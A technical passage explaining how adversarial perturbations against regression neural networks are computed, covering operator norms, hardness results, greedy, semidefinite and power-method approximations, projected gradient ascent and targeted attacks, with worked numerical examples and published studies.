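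Sometimes the attacker can alter only one group of inputs, such as the three colour values of a single pixel, but may choose which group. Balda and colleagues solve this case for an l-infinity budget. The attacker adds up the absolute gradient entries within each group, picks the group with the largest sum, and applies the sign rule inside it. If the example's inputs form the pairs (first, second) and (third, fourth), the sums are 6 and 3, so the attacker changes the first pair and moves the output by 0.6. Methods that take many steps can also restrict which inputs change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes one that multiplies the gradient by a matrix of zeros and ones at every iteration.

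In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, excluding some inputs from the attack made little difference. On the flight data, with an l2 budget of 0.1, the mean change from the clean prediction was 0.012 whether or not the attack included the categorical inputs. On a power plant data set with four inputs, excluding one reduced the mean change from 0.0040 to 0.0034.

On the red wine data, the attack on eight of the eleven inputs was slightly stronger than the attack on all of them, at 0.13 against 0.12. This would be impossible for an exact attack on the change from the clean prediction, because any perturbation of eight inputs is also allowed when attacking all eleven. Rounding may exaggerate the gap, and choosing the sign by the error against the target could contribute to it, but the same pattern appears at a budget of 0.2. Most likely, the wine network is too nonlinear over these distances for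 the first-order attack to find the true maximum.

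## How is the attack built when there are several outputs?

When a network has several outputs, each has its own gradient, and the best perturbation for one output is usually not the best for another. Take a network with two standardised inputs and two outputs, and suppose that its Jacobian at some point $x$ is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With an l-infinity budget of 1, an attacker who cares only about the first output applies the sign rule to its gradient, $(2,1)$, and raises both inputs, which changes the two outputs by $(3,1)$. An attacker who cares only about the second output applies the rule to $(3,-2)$, raising the first input and lowering the second, which changes the outputs by $(1,5)$. The second input cannot be both raised and lowered, so an attacker who cares about both outputs uses the output norm to compare $(3,1)$ with $(1,5)$.

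In the linear approximation the output perturbation is $Je$, and the attack problem becomes

$$\max_{\|e\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|Je\|_q=\varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p\to q},\qquad \|J\|_{p\to q}=\max_{\|e\|_p\le 1}\|Je\|_q .$$

The operator norm of $J$ from $p$ to $q$, written $\|J\|_{p\to q}$, is the largest output size in norm $q$ that $J$ can produce from an input of size 1 in norm $p$. The budget only scales the answer, because doubling $e$ doubles $Je$. The example's figures use a budget of 1, so a budget of 0.1 gives a tenth of each. With a single output, $J$ has one row and the operator norm is the dual norm of the gradient.

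Balda and colleagues formulate the attack this way for an l2 output norm. Gupta and colleagues do so for any pair of norms, though their formula has "minimize" where they mean "maximize". For a budget weighted by the covariance matrix, they replace $J$ with $J\Sigma^{1/2}$, and everything below then applies to that matrix.

### What each output norm counts

The l1 output norm adds up the absolute changes in all outputs. It suits cases where every error does harm and the harm adds up, such as a forecast of electricity demand for 24 separate hours. The l-infinity norm counts only the output that changes most, which suits a system that fails as soon as one reading leaves its safe range. The l2 norm lies between the two. It counts every output, but a change of 4 in one output counts for more than a change of 2 in each of two outputs.

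Under an l2 budget, the attacker in the example chooses a different perturbation for each of them:

| Output norm | Best perturbation | Change in the two outputs | Size in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0.98, −0.20) | (1.77, 3.33) | 5.10 |
| l2 | (0.92, −0.38) | (1.47, 3.54) | 3.83 |
| l-infinity | (0.83, −0.55) | (1.11, 3.61) | 3.61 |

In each successive row of the table, the attacker gives up more of the change in the first output for a small increase in the second. Choosing the wrong norm weakens the attack slightly here. The perturbation that maximizes the largest change in any single output produces a total change of 4.71, when 5.10 was possible.

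### The nine pairs of norms

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) sets out the operator norm for all nine combinations of l1, l2 and l-infinity. Six have direct solutions, and Gupta and colleagues list the optimal perturbation for each.

| Input budget | l1 output norm | l2 output norm | l-infinity output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
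| l1 | largest l1 norm of a column | largest l2 norm of a column | largest absolute entry |
| l2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest l2 norm of a row |
| l-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest l1 norm of a row |

For an l1 budget, write $J_i$ for column $i$ of the Jacobian, which lists how every output responds to input $i$. Then $Je=\sum_i e_iJ_i$, and by the triangle inequality

$$\|Je\|_q\le\sum_i|e_i|\,\|J_i\|_q\le\Big(\max_i\|J_i\|_q\Big)\|e\|_1 .$$

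The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on the input whose column is largest. The argument works for any output norm, which only affects which column is largest.

The l-infinity norm of the output change is the largest change in any single output. The attacker therefore solves the one-output problem for each row of the Jacobian, using the closed forms for a single gradient, and keeps the perturbation for the row with the largest dual norm.

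With l2 on both sides, the squared output size is $e^{\top}J^{\top}Je$, and its maximum over vectors of length 1 is the largest eigenvalue of $J^{\top}J$. The square root of that eigenvalue is the largest singular value of $J$, and the winning perturbation is the matching eigenvector. In the example,

$$J^{\top}J=\begin{pmatrix}13&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $9\pm\sqrt{32}$, or about 14.66 and 3.34. The largest singular value is therefore $\sqrt{14.66}\approx 3.83$. Geometrically, $J$ turns the disc of allowed perturbations into a filled ellipse, and the attacker aims for the end of its long axis.

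Here are all nine values for the example, with the perturbation that achieves each:

| Input budget | l1 output norm | l2 output norm | l-infinity output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 5, by (1, 0) | 3.61, by (1, 0) | 3, by (1, 0) |
| l2 | 5.10, by (0.98, −0.20) | 3.83, by (0.92, −0.38) | 3.61, by (0.83, −0.55) |
| l-infinity | 6, by (1, −1) | 5.10, by (1, −1) | 5, by (1, −1) |

Reversing both signs of a perturbation gives an output change of the same size. The values 3.61 and 5.10 repeat only because the entries 2 and −2 in this matrix have the same magnitude. Under the l1 budget, perturbing the first input gives the largest output change in every output norm, since its column $(2,3)$ is larger than $(1,-2)$ in all three norms. With other numbers, the best input to perturb could depend on the output norm. For example, a column $(3,3)$ has a larger l1 norm than a column $(0,5)$, but a smaller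 l-infinity norm.

The attack is harder to compute exactly for values of $p$ and $q$ outside this table. A closed form exists for every $p$ when there is one output, but with several outputs, efficient exact methods exist only when $p=1$, $q=\infty$ or $p=q=2$, according to *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023).

### Why three pairs are hard

The size $\|Je\|_q$ is a convex function of $e$, so its maximum over a shape with flat sides is reached at a corner. The l1 ball has few enough corners to check them all quickly, but the l-infinity ball has $2^n$ for $n$ inputs. Reversing all the signs in $e$ doesn't change the size, so only $2^{n-1}$ corners need to be checked.

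Ten inputs give 512 sign combinations, which are quick to search, but 50 inputs give about $5.6\times10^{14}$. With an l-infinity output norm, the attacker can avoid this search by treating the rows one at a time. An l1 or l2 output norm combines the rows, and a sign that helps one output may hurt another.

An invented network with three thermometers as inputs shows the conflict. It outputs the difference between each pair of readings, so its Jacobian is

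$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker can shift each reading by up to 1 and wants to change the three differences by as much as possible in total. If two readings both shift by the full 1, their difference changes by 2 when they move in opposite directions and by 0 when they move in the same direction. With three thermometers, at least two must move in the same direction, so the largest possible total change is 4.

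With more thermometers and an arbitrary list of pairs, the attacker has to split the thermometers into two groups so that as many listed pairs as possible are separated. This is MaxCut, a classic problem about networks of points and lines, and it is NP-hard: an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also solve a long list of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, use this construction for a short proof. If $M$ is the matrix of differences, then

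$$\|M\|_{\infty\to q}=2\,(\text{largest number of separated pairs})^{1/q} .$$

Computing the operator norm would also give the answer to MaxCut. For the three thermometers, the formula gives a norm of $2\cdot2=4$ for $q=1$ and $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ for $q=2$. As $q$ grows, the exponent $1/q$ goes to zero, and at $q=\infty$ the norm is 2 however the pairs are arranged. That case is easy because separating any one pair is enough to reach 2.

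The proof concerns the worst-case matrices, and a particular Jacobian may be much easier. For example, if it has no negative entries, raising one input never offsets the effect of raising another, so the best l-infinity attack raises every input. Guth and colleagues note that the norm of such a matrix can be computed exactly whenever $p\ge q$, which includes all three hard pairs. The same applies to a Jacobian whose negative entries all disappear when the signs of some inputs or outputs are reversed.

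### A search over two directions

The remaining hard pair, from l2 to l1, has no corners in its input ball. To see where the difficulty comes from, apply the definition of the dual norm to the output:

$$\|J\|_{p\to q}=\max_{\|e\|_p\le1,\;\|u\|_{q^*}\le1}u\cdot Je=\max_{\|u\|_{q^*}\le1}\|J^{\top}u\|_{p^*} .$$

The attacker searches for an input direction $e$ and an output direction $u$ together. The vector $u$ assigns a weight to each output, so $u\cdot T(x)$ is a single number with gradient $J^{\top}u$. For any fixed $u$, this is the one-output problem, which has a closed-form answer, so the only difficulty is finding the right $u$.

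For an l-infinity output norm, $u$ only has to pick out one output. For an l1 output norm, $u$ is a pattern of signs, one per output, which amounts to a guess about which outputs will rise and which will fall. The example has two patterns to try:

| Output signs $u$ | Gradient $J^{\top}u$ | Its l-infinity norm (l1 budget) | Its l2 norm (l2 budget) | Its l1 norm (l-infinity budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
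| (1, 1) | (5, −1) | 5 | 5.10 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 3) | 3 | 3.16 | 4 |

The pattern $(1,1)$ gives the largest value for every budget, so its row contains all three values for the l1 output norm. The l2 attack is the gradient $(5,-1)$ scaled to length 1, which is the $(0.98,-0.20)$ found earlier.

This is an exact method for $q=1$ when there are few outputs. Each sign pattern requires one gradient computation, and there are 512 patterns for 10 outputs, 524,288 for 20 and 537 million for 30. The duality formula also shows that $\|J\|_{2\to1}$ equals $\|J^{\top}\|_{\infty\to2}$, so the pair from l2 to l1 is the pair from l-infinity to l2 with inputs and outputs exchanged, and it is just as hard. For the pair from l-infinity to l1, the attacker can search over input signs or output signs, whichever are fewer.

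### Aiming at chosen outputs

If some outputs matter more than others, the attacker multiplies each output by a weight before taking the norm. The problem is then to find $\|WJ\|_{p\to q}$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Multiplying by $W$ scales each row of the Jacobian by its output's weight, and the rest of the method is unchanged. Weights can also put outputs with different units on a common scale, for instance by dividing each output by its largest tolerable error.

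Weighting the outputs can reverse the direction in which the attacker changes an input. Suppose that the first output in the example has weight $w$ and the second has weight 1, with an l-infinity budget and an l1 output norm. Raising both inputs gives a score of $3w+1$, while raising the first and lowering the second gives $w+5$. The attacker therefore lowers the second input when $w<2$ and raises it when $w>2$.

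A mask is the special case where each weight is 1 or 0. Gupta and colleagues mask the inputs, but masking the outputs is simpler, since it only deletes rows of the Jacobian. Masking the second output in the example leaves the gradient $(2,1)$, and the l-infinity attack raises both inputs. That attack also moves the second output by 1, because a mask does not keep the masked output constant. An attacker who has to keep the second output unchanged, perhaps because someone is monitoring it, needs to add the constraint $3e_1-2e_2=0$. The best perturbation is then $(0.67,1)$, and the change in the first output falls from 3 to 2.33.

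Norms also don't capture the direction of each output's change. If the attacker wants the first output to rise and the second to fall, no operator norm is needed. Setting $u=(1,-1)$ gives the gradient $(-1,3)$, and the closed forms then give the perturbation.

### When the network is already wrong

The operator norm measures the change from the clean prediction. If the attacker measures squared error from a target or from the true response instead, the existing error $b$ comes in:

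$$\|b+Je\|_2^2=\|b\|_2^2+2\,b\cdot Je+\|Je\|_2^2 .$$

With one output, the existing error can affect only whether the attack pushes the output up or down, but with several it can also change which inputs move together. Suppose the first output of the example is already 1 too high and the second is exact, so $b=(1,0)$. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.1, raising both inputs makes the error $(1.3,0.1)$, with an l2 size of 1.30. The perturbation that attains the operator norm, $(0.1,-0.1)$, makes the error $(1.1,0.5)$, with a size of 1.21. For this $b$, when both perturbations are scaled to the budget, they produce errors of equal size at a budget of 0.25, and the second produces the larger error above that.

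The middle term grows in proportion to the budget and the last one with its square, so for a small enough budget the attacker should maximise $b\cdot Je$, which means choosing $u=b$ and attacking along $J^{\top}b$. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) reports the same pattern in networks that replace a numerical solver. The effect of actual attacks followed the size of $J^{\top}b$ more closely than the operator norm, especially at small budgets. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the error, meaning the network's output minus the solver's.

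Gupta and colleagues assume that the network is accurate, so they drop $b$ when they choose the direction and use the target only when they compare the candidates on the real network. Adding the perturbation along $J^{\top}b$ to the candidates would require one more gradient, and in a case like the one above, this perturbation would beat the others.

### Approximate methods for the hard pairs

Balda and colleagues propose a greedy rule for an l-infinity budget and an l2 output norm. It has four steps:

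1. Sort the inputs by the l2 norm of their columns, largest first.
2. Raise the first input by the full budget.
3. For each later input, take the inner product of its column with the output change so far.
4. Raise the input if the inner product is positive and lower it if it is negative.

In the two-output example, the inner product of $(1,-2)$ with $(2,3)$ is $-4$, so the rule lowers the second input and finds the best perturbation. If an inner product is zero, as happens with the third thermometer, either direction is equally good at that step. A program that defines the sign of zero as zero would leave that thermometer's reading unchanged, and the l2 size of the output change would be 2.45 instead of 2.83.

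The rule is fast, but Balda and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee of finding the optimum. It fails on this Jacobian with three inputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0&3\\1&4&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two columns have a small positive inner product, so the rule raises both inputs, then raises the third. The outputs change by $(7,3)$, with an l2 size of 7.62. Lowering the second input instead changes them by $(7,-5)$, with a size of 8.60. The rule set the second sign using only the first two columns, but the third column makes the opposite sign better. A simple repair is to go back over the inputs afterwards and reverse any single sign if doing so increases the size of the output change, which here finds the optimum.

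The greedy rule never does worse than the root-mean-square result of random noise with the same budget. Each step adds at least the squared length of the new column to the squared output size, so the final squared size is at least the sum of all the squared column lengths, which is exactly what random signs achieve on average.

**Semidefinite relaxation** comes with a much stronger guarantee. For an l-infinity budget and an l2 output norm, the squared output size is

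$$\sum_{i,j}e_ie_j\,(J_i\cdot J_j)\qquad\text{with every } e_i=\pm1 .$$

The relaxation replaces each sign $e_i$ with a unit vector $v_i$ in a space of many dimensions, and each product $e_ie_j$ with the inner product $v_i\cdot v_j$. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line, so the new maximum is at least as large as the old one. The new problem is convex, unlike the original, and a computer can solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

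For the three thermometers, the sum to maximise is $6-2(v_1\cdot v_2+v_2\cdot v_3+v_3\cdot v_1)$. It is largest when the three vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which makes each inner product $-\tfrac12$ and the sum 9. The relaxation therefore gives an upper bound of $\sqrt9=3$ on the output change, slightly above the true maximum of 2.83. To recover a perturbation, the attacker draws a random direction and gives each input the sign of its vector's inner product with that direction. These vectors always split two to one, which is the best split.

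In general, the true operator norm from l-infinity to l2 is at least $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 80%, of the relaxed value, and the same holds from l2 to l1. *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (2018) proves that guaranteeing a better factor for every matrix is NP-hard, so for these two pairs the method's guarantee is as good as any fast method's can be.

The guarantee is slightly worse for the pair from l-infinity to l1, where the worst ratio of the relaxed value to the true one is Grothendieck's constant, as *Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding* (2018) explains. The constant's exact value is unknown, but it is at most about 1.78, so the true norm is at least 56% of the relaxed value. Guth and colleagues quote a factor of at most $\pi/2\approx1.57$ for all three hard pairs, but this is too low for the pair from l-infinity to l1 because Grothendieck's constant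 is known to be larger.

The drawback is the amount of computation, which Balda and colleagues put at the order of $n^6$ for $n$ inputs, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies it by 64. They considered this too slow for images, so they turned to the greedy rule.

### The power method

The search over two directions suggests another approach, which is to improve $e$ and $u$ in turn. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use this generalised power method, originally due to Boyd, on image classifiers. Each round has two halves:

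1. Compute the output change $Je$ for the current perturbation and choose the best $u$ for it. For an l1 output norm, $u$ consists of the signs of $Je$. For l2, it is $Je$ scaled to length 1, and for l-infinity it picks out the largest entry.
2. Compute the gradient $J^{\top}u$ and choose the best $e$ for it with the one-output closed form, such as the sign rule for an l-infinity budget.

Neither half can reduce $u\cdot Je$, so the output change never shrinks from one round to the next. With l2 on both sides, this is the power method for the largest singular value, and it finds that value from almost any starting point.

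For the hard pairs, Boyd's method can get stuck. In the two-output example with an l-infinity budget and an l2 output norm, starting from $(1,1)$ changes the outputs by $(3,1)$. The gradient for that direction is proportional to $J^{\top}(3,1)=(9,1)$, whose signs are again $(1,1)$, so the method stops at an output size of 3.16, although $(1,-1)$ would reach 5.10. Starting from $(1,0)$, the input with the largest column, gives $J^{\top}(2,3)=(13,-4)$, whose signs are those of the optimum, $(1,-1)$. Guth and colleagues confirm that the method has no rigorous guarantee for arbitrary matrices, so an attacker should run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

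It also can't repair the greedy rule's mistake on the three-input Jacobian. The gradient at $(1,1,1)$ is proportional to $(31,12,15)$, so no sign changes. The entry for the second input includes that input's own contribution to the output change, which always favours the sign it already has. Testing single sign reversals avoids this because it compares the actual output sizes.

Roth and colleagues connect the power method with attacks that repeatedly step along the gradient of the output change and return to the allowed set after each step. If the network is exactly linear within the budget, such an attack with very large steps becomes the power method. When the target is unknown, Balda and colleagues start their one-step attack from a random perturbation $r$. In the linear approximation, the gradient of the squared deviation at $r$ is $2J^{\top}Jr$, so their attack is a single round of the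 power method started from $r$. One round may be far from enough. Roth and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where a single gradient is generally a poor substitute for the top singular vector.

### When the Jacobian is too large to store

A network that outputs an image has a Jacobian with one row for every output value and one column for every input value. Balda and colleagues calculate that the Jacobian of an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input, has around $8\times10^{11}$ entries for colour pictures of 680 by 480 pixels. At four bytes each, the entries would take up more than three terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate 30 terabytes for one layer of an image classifier with a batch of 64 pictures.

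The power method needs only the products $Je$ and $J^{\top}u$, not the whole matrix $J$. The product $J^{\top}u$ is the gradient of the single number $u\cdot T(x)$, so one backpropagation pass computes it. Khrulkov and Oseledets compute $Je$ by differentiating a second time. The number $e\cdot J^{\top}u$ is linear in $u$, and its gradient with respect to $u$ is $Je$. In their experiments, each product takes a fraction of a second, and about 60 rounds were enough for good accuracy.

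The direct solutions don't need the stored matrix either. An attacker can compute one row at a time, note its norm and discard it. For the autoencoder, finding the best row this way takes nearly a million backpropagation passes for a single picture. An l1 attack needs a similar number of passes to compare the columns. At this scale, even the "easy" pairs are impractical to solve directly, so the power method is useful for them too, although it can still stop short of the maximum. For instance, with an l-infinity budget and an l-infinity output norm, if the method starts from $(1,1)$ in the two-output example, it stops at 3 instead of reaching 5.

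Khrulkov and Oseledets also stack the Jacobians for several pictures into one matrix and attack that matrix, which gives a single perturbation that works on many inputs. Perturbations they built from 64 pictures changed the predicted label on more than 40% of 50,000 others, for each of three classifiers. The same construction makes operator norms relevant to a regression network with a single output. A sensor with a constant offset adds the same error to every record, and to find the worst such offset, one stacks the gradients at many records into a matrix. With an l1 output norm, the operator norm divided by the number of records is the largest average change in the prediction, to first order. If the gradients at two records were $(2,1)$ and $(3,-2)$, the worst constant offset under an l-infinity budget of 1 would be $(1,-1)$, with an average change of 3. Choosing a separate perturbation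 for each record would raise the average to 4.

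## What if the network is not close to linear?

The closed-form attacks use the derivatives at $x$ as if they applied across the whole budget. In a ReLU network they apply only until a hidden unit switches on or off. Take the four-input example with gradient $(4,-2,2,-1)$ and add a hidden unit that is inactive at $x$, so that a perturbation changes the output by

$$F(e)=4e_1-2e_2+2e_3-e_4+4\max(0,\;2e_1+e_2-0.05).$$

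With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the sign rule gives the perturbation $(0.1,-0.1,0.1,-0.1)$ and predicts a change of 0.9. The actual change is 1.1, because the extra unit switches on along the way. But $(0.1,0.1,0.1,-0.1)$ would change the output by 1.5. The sign rule misses this perturbation because it uses only the gradient at $x$, where raising the second input lowers the output, but doing so raises the output once the extra unit is active.

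### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed for classifiers in 2014, applies the sign rule to the gradient of a loss. It takes one backpropagation pass and one step that uses the whole budget. Projected gradient ascent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start at $e=0$ or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective at $x+e$.
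3. Add a step of size $\alpha$ in the best direction for the chosen norm.
4. If $e$ is now outside the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation inside.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the perturbation that moved the output furthest.

Most papers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD. The l-infinity version without a random start is also known as the basic iterative method. In the example, with $\alpha=0.04$, it finds the better perturbation in seven steps:

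| Step | Perturbation | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (0.08, −0.08, 0.08, −0.08) | 0.84 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.04, 0.1, −0.1) | 1.22 |
| 7 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 1.50 |

The extra unit is active after the second step, which changes the gradient to $(12,2,2,-1)$, so the second input turns around.

Step size matters because an input that starts in the wrong direction has to turn around and move further to reach its limit. Balda and colleagues divide the budget into $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$. The sum can never exceed $\varepsilon$, so they need no projection, but an input that starts in the wrong direction can't reach the limit on the other side. In the example, ten such steps leave the second input at −0.02 and change the output by only 1.26. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*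 (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) uses ten steps of $4\varepsilon/30$ each to attack a network that forecasts electricity prices. With these steps, an input can take one step in the wrong direction and still reach its limit on the other side. In the example, the second input takes four wrong steps, which is too many to reach the limit, and the output changes by 1.35.

### The step and the projection in each norm

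The best direction for a step is the one-output closed form for the same norm, with $\alpha$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Each norm also has its own way back to the ball:

| Budget | Step for gradient $g$ | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | $\alpha\operatorname{sign}(g)$ | clip every entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ |
| l2 | $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$ | multiply $e$ by $\varepsilon/\|e\|_2$ |
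| l1 | $\alpha$ on the input with the largest $\lvert g_i\rvert$ | soft-threshold |

Soft-thresholding moves every entry towards zero by the same amount $\lambda$ and sets an entry to zero if it would cross over. As *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) sets out, the result is

$$\operatorname{sign}(e_i)\,\max(|e_i|-\lambda,\,0),$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the absolute values add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose that the budget is 0.2 and a step has led to $(0.25,-0.15,0.05)$, whose l1 size is 0.45. With $\lambda=0.1$, the projection is $(0.15,-0.05,0)$. Rescaling would also bring the size down to 0.2, but it gives $(0.11,-0.07,0.02)$, which is further from the starting point and spends part of the budget on the third input.

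We find $\lambda$ by sorting the absolute values of the entries. For the $k$ largest values, the candidate is their sum minus $\varepsilon$, divided by $k$. $\lambda$ is the candidate for the largest $k$ at which all $k$ values exceed it. Here $k=2$ gives $(0.4-0.2)/2=0.1$, while $k=3$ gives 0.083, which is more than the third value, so $\lambda=0.1$.

### Why l1 attacks need sparse steps

For the gradient $(4,-2,2,-1)$, the single-input l1 attack moves the output by 4 per unit of budget, while spreading the budget equally over all four inputs would move it by only 2.25.

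The difference is much greater for images. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour pictures, each with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and a common l1 budget for it is 12. An attack that spreads this budget equally changes each value by about 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255, while an attack that concentrates it can raise 12 values from zero to full brightness.

But changing one value per step is too slow, since 100 steps can change at most 100 of the 3,072 values. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed a compromise called SLIDE, which selects a fixed share of the inputs, those with the largest gradient entries, and moves them by equal amounts.

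In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) give a better reason for moving several inputs at once. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can only use the part of the l1 ball inside this box. They prove that the best first-order step is to take the inputs in decreasing order of $|g_i|$ and push each to the end of its range until the budget runs out.

Suppose the inputs in the example are pixel values between 0 and 1, now at $(0.9,0.3,0.5,0.5)$, and the l1 budget is 0.5. The ordinary l1 step raises the first input by 0.5, but clipping reduces this to 0.1, so the linearised output moves by 0.4. The better step raises the first input by 0.1, lowers the second by 0.3 to zero and uses the remaining 0.1 of the budget on the third, which moves the linearised output by 1.2.

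If pixel values are random, each has room for a change of 0.5 on average. A budget of 12 should therefore cover about 24 pixels, and Croce and Hein calculate that the expected number is slightly higher. The ranges usually matter less for standardised tabular data, but they can still matter, as in the malware data, where most entries are zero and those that are counts can only increase.

### Returning to both the ball and the valid range

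Earlier l1 attacks projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped to the box $[0,1]$, which can leave part of the budget unused. For example, suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.3 and the proposed change is $(0.5,0.3)$. Soft-thresholding gives $(0.25,0.05)$, and clipping reduces this to $(0.1,0.05)$, which uses only half the budget. The nearest allowed change is $(0.1,0.2)$, obtained by subtracting $\lambda=0.1$ from both entries and capping each result at the room available in the box. The value of $\lambda$ is chosen so that the capped values add up to the budget.

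Croce and Hein show that this exact projection takes essentially no longer than the ordinary one. *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) had already extended the l1 projection to limited ranges. Its simplification requires every range to contain zero, which is true for perturbations because an input can always be left unchanged.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that the shortcut of applying two projections in a row is exact under an l-infinity budget, in either order. Under an l2 budget, the shortcut always gives an allowed perturbation, but generally not the nearest one.

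Croce and Hein's full attack also adapts the number of inputs it changes per step. It starts with a fifth of them and later reduces the number, based on how many inputs the best perturbation so far has changed. In its stronger version, the first 30% of the steps use three times the budget and the next 30% use twice the budget, with a projection onto the smaller ball between phases. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, SLIDE reduced accuracy to 32.3% after 100 steps, and this attack reduced it to 27.1%. The geometry is the same for a regression network, but these figures come from an image classifier.

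Kortmann and Cramer enforce valid ranges only once, after the last step. They undo any change to the solar forecast at night and set negative forecasts of load, wind and solar power to zero. Under their l-infinity budget, this doesn't reduce how much the other inputs can change. But the earlier gradients were computed on impossible inputs, such as a forecast of solar power at midnight, so the rest of the perturbation may not suit the network's final input well.

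### Zero gradients at the start

The squared deviation from the clean prediction has zero gradient at $e=0$, and the sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts there stays there no matter how many steps it takes. Balda and colleagues compute the gradient at a random point nearby but add the resulting step to the perturbation itself, not to the random point, so the random offset uses none of the perturbation budget. Kortmann and Cramer keep the starting point but add a little random noise to the clean prediction and use the sum as the reference output.

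With one output, either remedy chooses the direction at random. If the noise is $\nu$, the gradient at the start is $-2\nu g$, so a positive $\nu$ pushes the output down and a negative one pushes it up. In the example, pushing up can reach 1.5, but pushing down reaches only 0.9. As with a single step, it is safer to follow the gradient of the output itself and try both directions.

With several outputs, such as Kortmann and Cramer's 24 hourly prices, the noise determines the random mixture of outputs used in the first step. Later steps follow the deviation that has built up by then, much as in the power method, so it is worth trying several starts here too.

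### A flat region can hide a steep one

None of these remedies helps if the output itself is flat around $x$. Consider a network with a single input that computes

$$f(x)=10\max(0,\;x-0.05).$$

At $x=0$ the derivative is zero, so a first-order attack predicts no change for any budget, but a step of 0.1 changes the output by 0.5.

A random start can get past the flat part. If the attacker picks a start uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, it has a 25% chance of being above 0.05, and following the gradient from there leads to 0.1. At least one of ten independent starts succeeds with a probability of 94%. Croce and Hein's larger first ball would also help, because a single random start with three times the budget has a 42% chance of succeeding.

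Random restarts work badly when there are many inputs. Suppose $x$ is the average of 100 inputs, each of which may move by 0.1. Raising all of them by 0.1 still changes the output by 0.5, but in a random start the increases and decreases nearly cancel. The average then has a standard deviation of about 0.006, so the threshold of 0.05 is almost nine standard deviations away, and no realistic number of restarts will reach it. An attack that finds only small deviations therefore doesn't prove that the network is safe.

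A starting point chosen for its output is more promising. In *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers of handwritten digits. They found it better to start from a random picture already in the target class, and then reduce its distance from the original, than to start from the original itself. An attacker on a regression network could likewise start from another record whose prediction is far from the clean one, then move towards the original record to meet the budget.

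Their method also uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. On an ordinarily trained network, its successful perturbations had a median l2 size of 1.22, compared with 1.24 for the best competing attack. The competing attack did better on two networks trained to resist attacks. Second derivatives would not reveal the flat-region problem either, because the output of a ReLU network is linear between the points where units switch, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

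### Pulling the output to a chosen value

An attacker often wants a particular wrong answer. Levin, Meng and colleagues studied an early case in *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index* (2019). Their network estimates body mass index from a photo of a face, and they imagine an insurer that uses such estimates to decide on coverage. A client might want to appear healthier, and an enemy might want the client to appear obese.

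The attacker chooses an interval from $L$ to $U$ and minimises the squared distance from its midpoint:

$$\Big(T(x+e)-\frac{L+U}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

The gradient of this objective is nonzero at $e=0$ unless the prediction is already at the midpoint or the network is flat there. After every gradient step, the attacker clips the pixels to the range 0 to 255. The attack stops as soon as the picture, rounded to whole pixel values, gives a prediction inside the interval, which keeps the perturbation small even though there is no fixed budget.

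Levin and colleagues ran the attack on 2,045 photos from prison records and 4,206 from Reddit, once with a target range of 18.7 to 24.9 ("normal weight") and once with 30 to 40. On the prison photos, the largest change to any pixel value was about 5 out of 255.

Their examples also show that the three norms can give very different sizes for the same attack. One attack lowered a prediction from 25.48 to 24.01 with an l2 size of 72.4, and another lowered one from 31.51 to 18.76 with an l2 size of 312. Both had an l-infinity size of 1. Since the pixels are whole numbers, every altered value moved by exactly one level, so the l1 size is the number of altered values, which equals the square of the l2 size. The first attack altered about 5,200 values out of 154,587, and the second about 97,000. The two attacks are therefore equal in the l-infinity norm, but the second is almost 19 times as large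 in the l1 norm.

The second attack also overshot. The prediction should have stopped just below 24.9, the nearer end of the interval, but it came out at the other end. Levin and colleagues attribute such outliers to rounding, which changes each pixel value by at most half a level but can change tens of thousands of values at once.

The size of the change can also be part of the objective. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* adapts Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack on classifiers, which minimises the l2 size of the change plus $c$ times a penalty for missing the target. The attacked input has the form $\tfrac12(\tanh\omega+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every $\omega$, so the attacker can adjust $\omega$ freely without projection. If $c$ is too small, the output misses its target, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Beuzeville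 and colleagues point out that finding a good value often takes a computationally intensive search.

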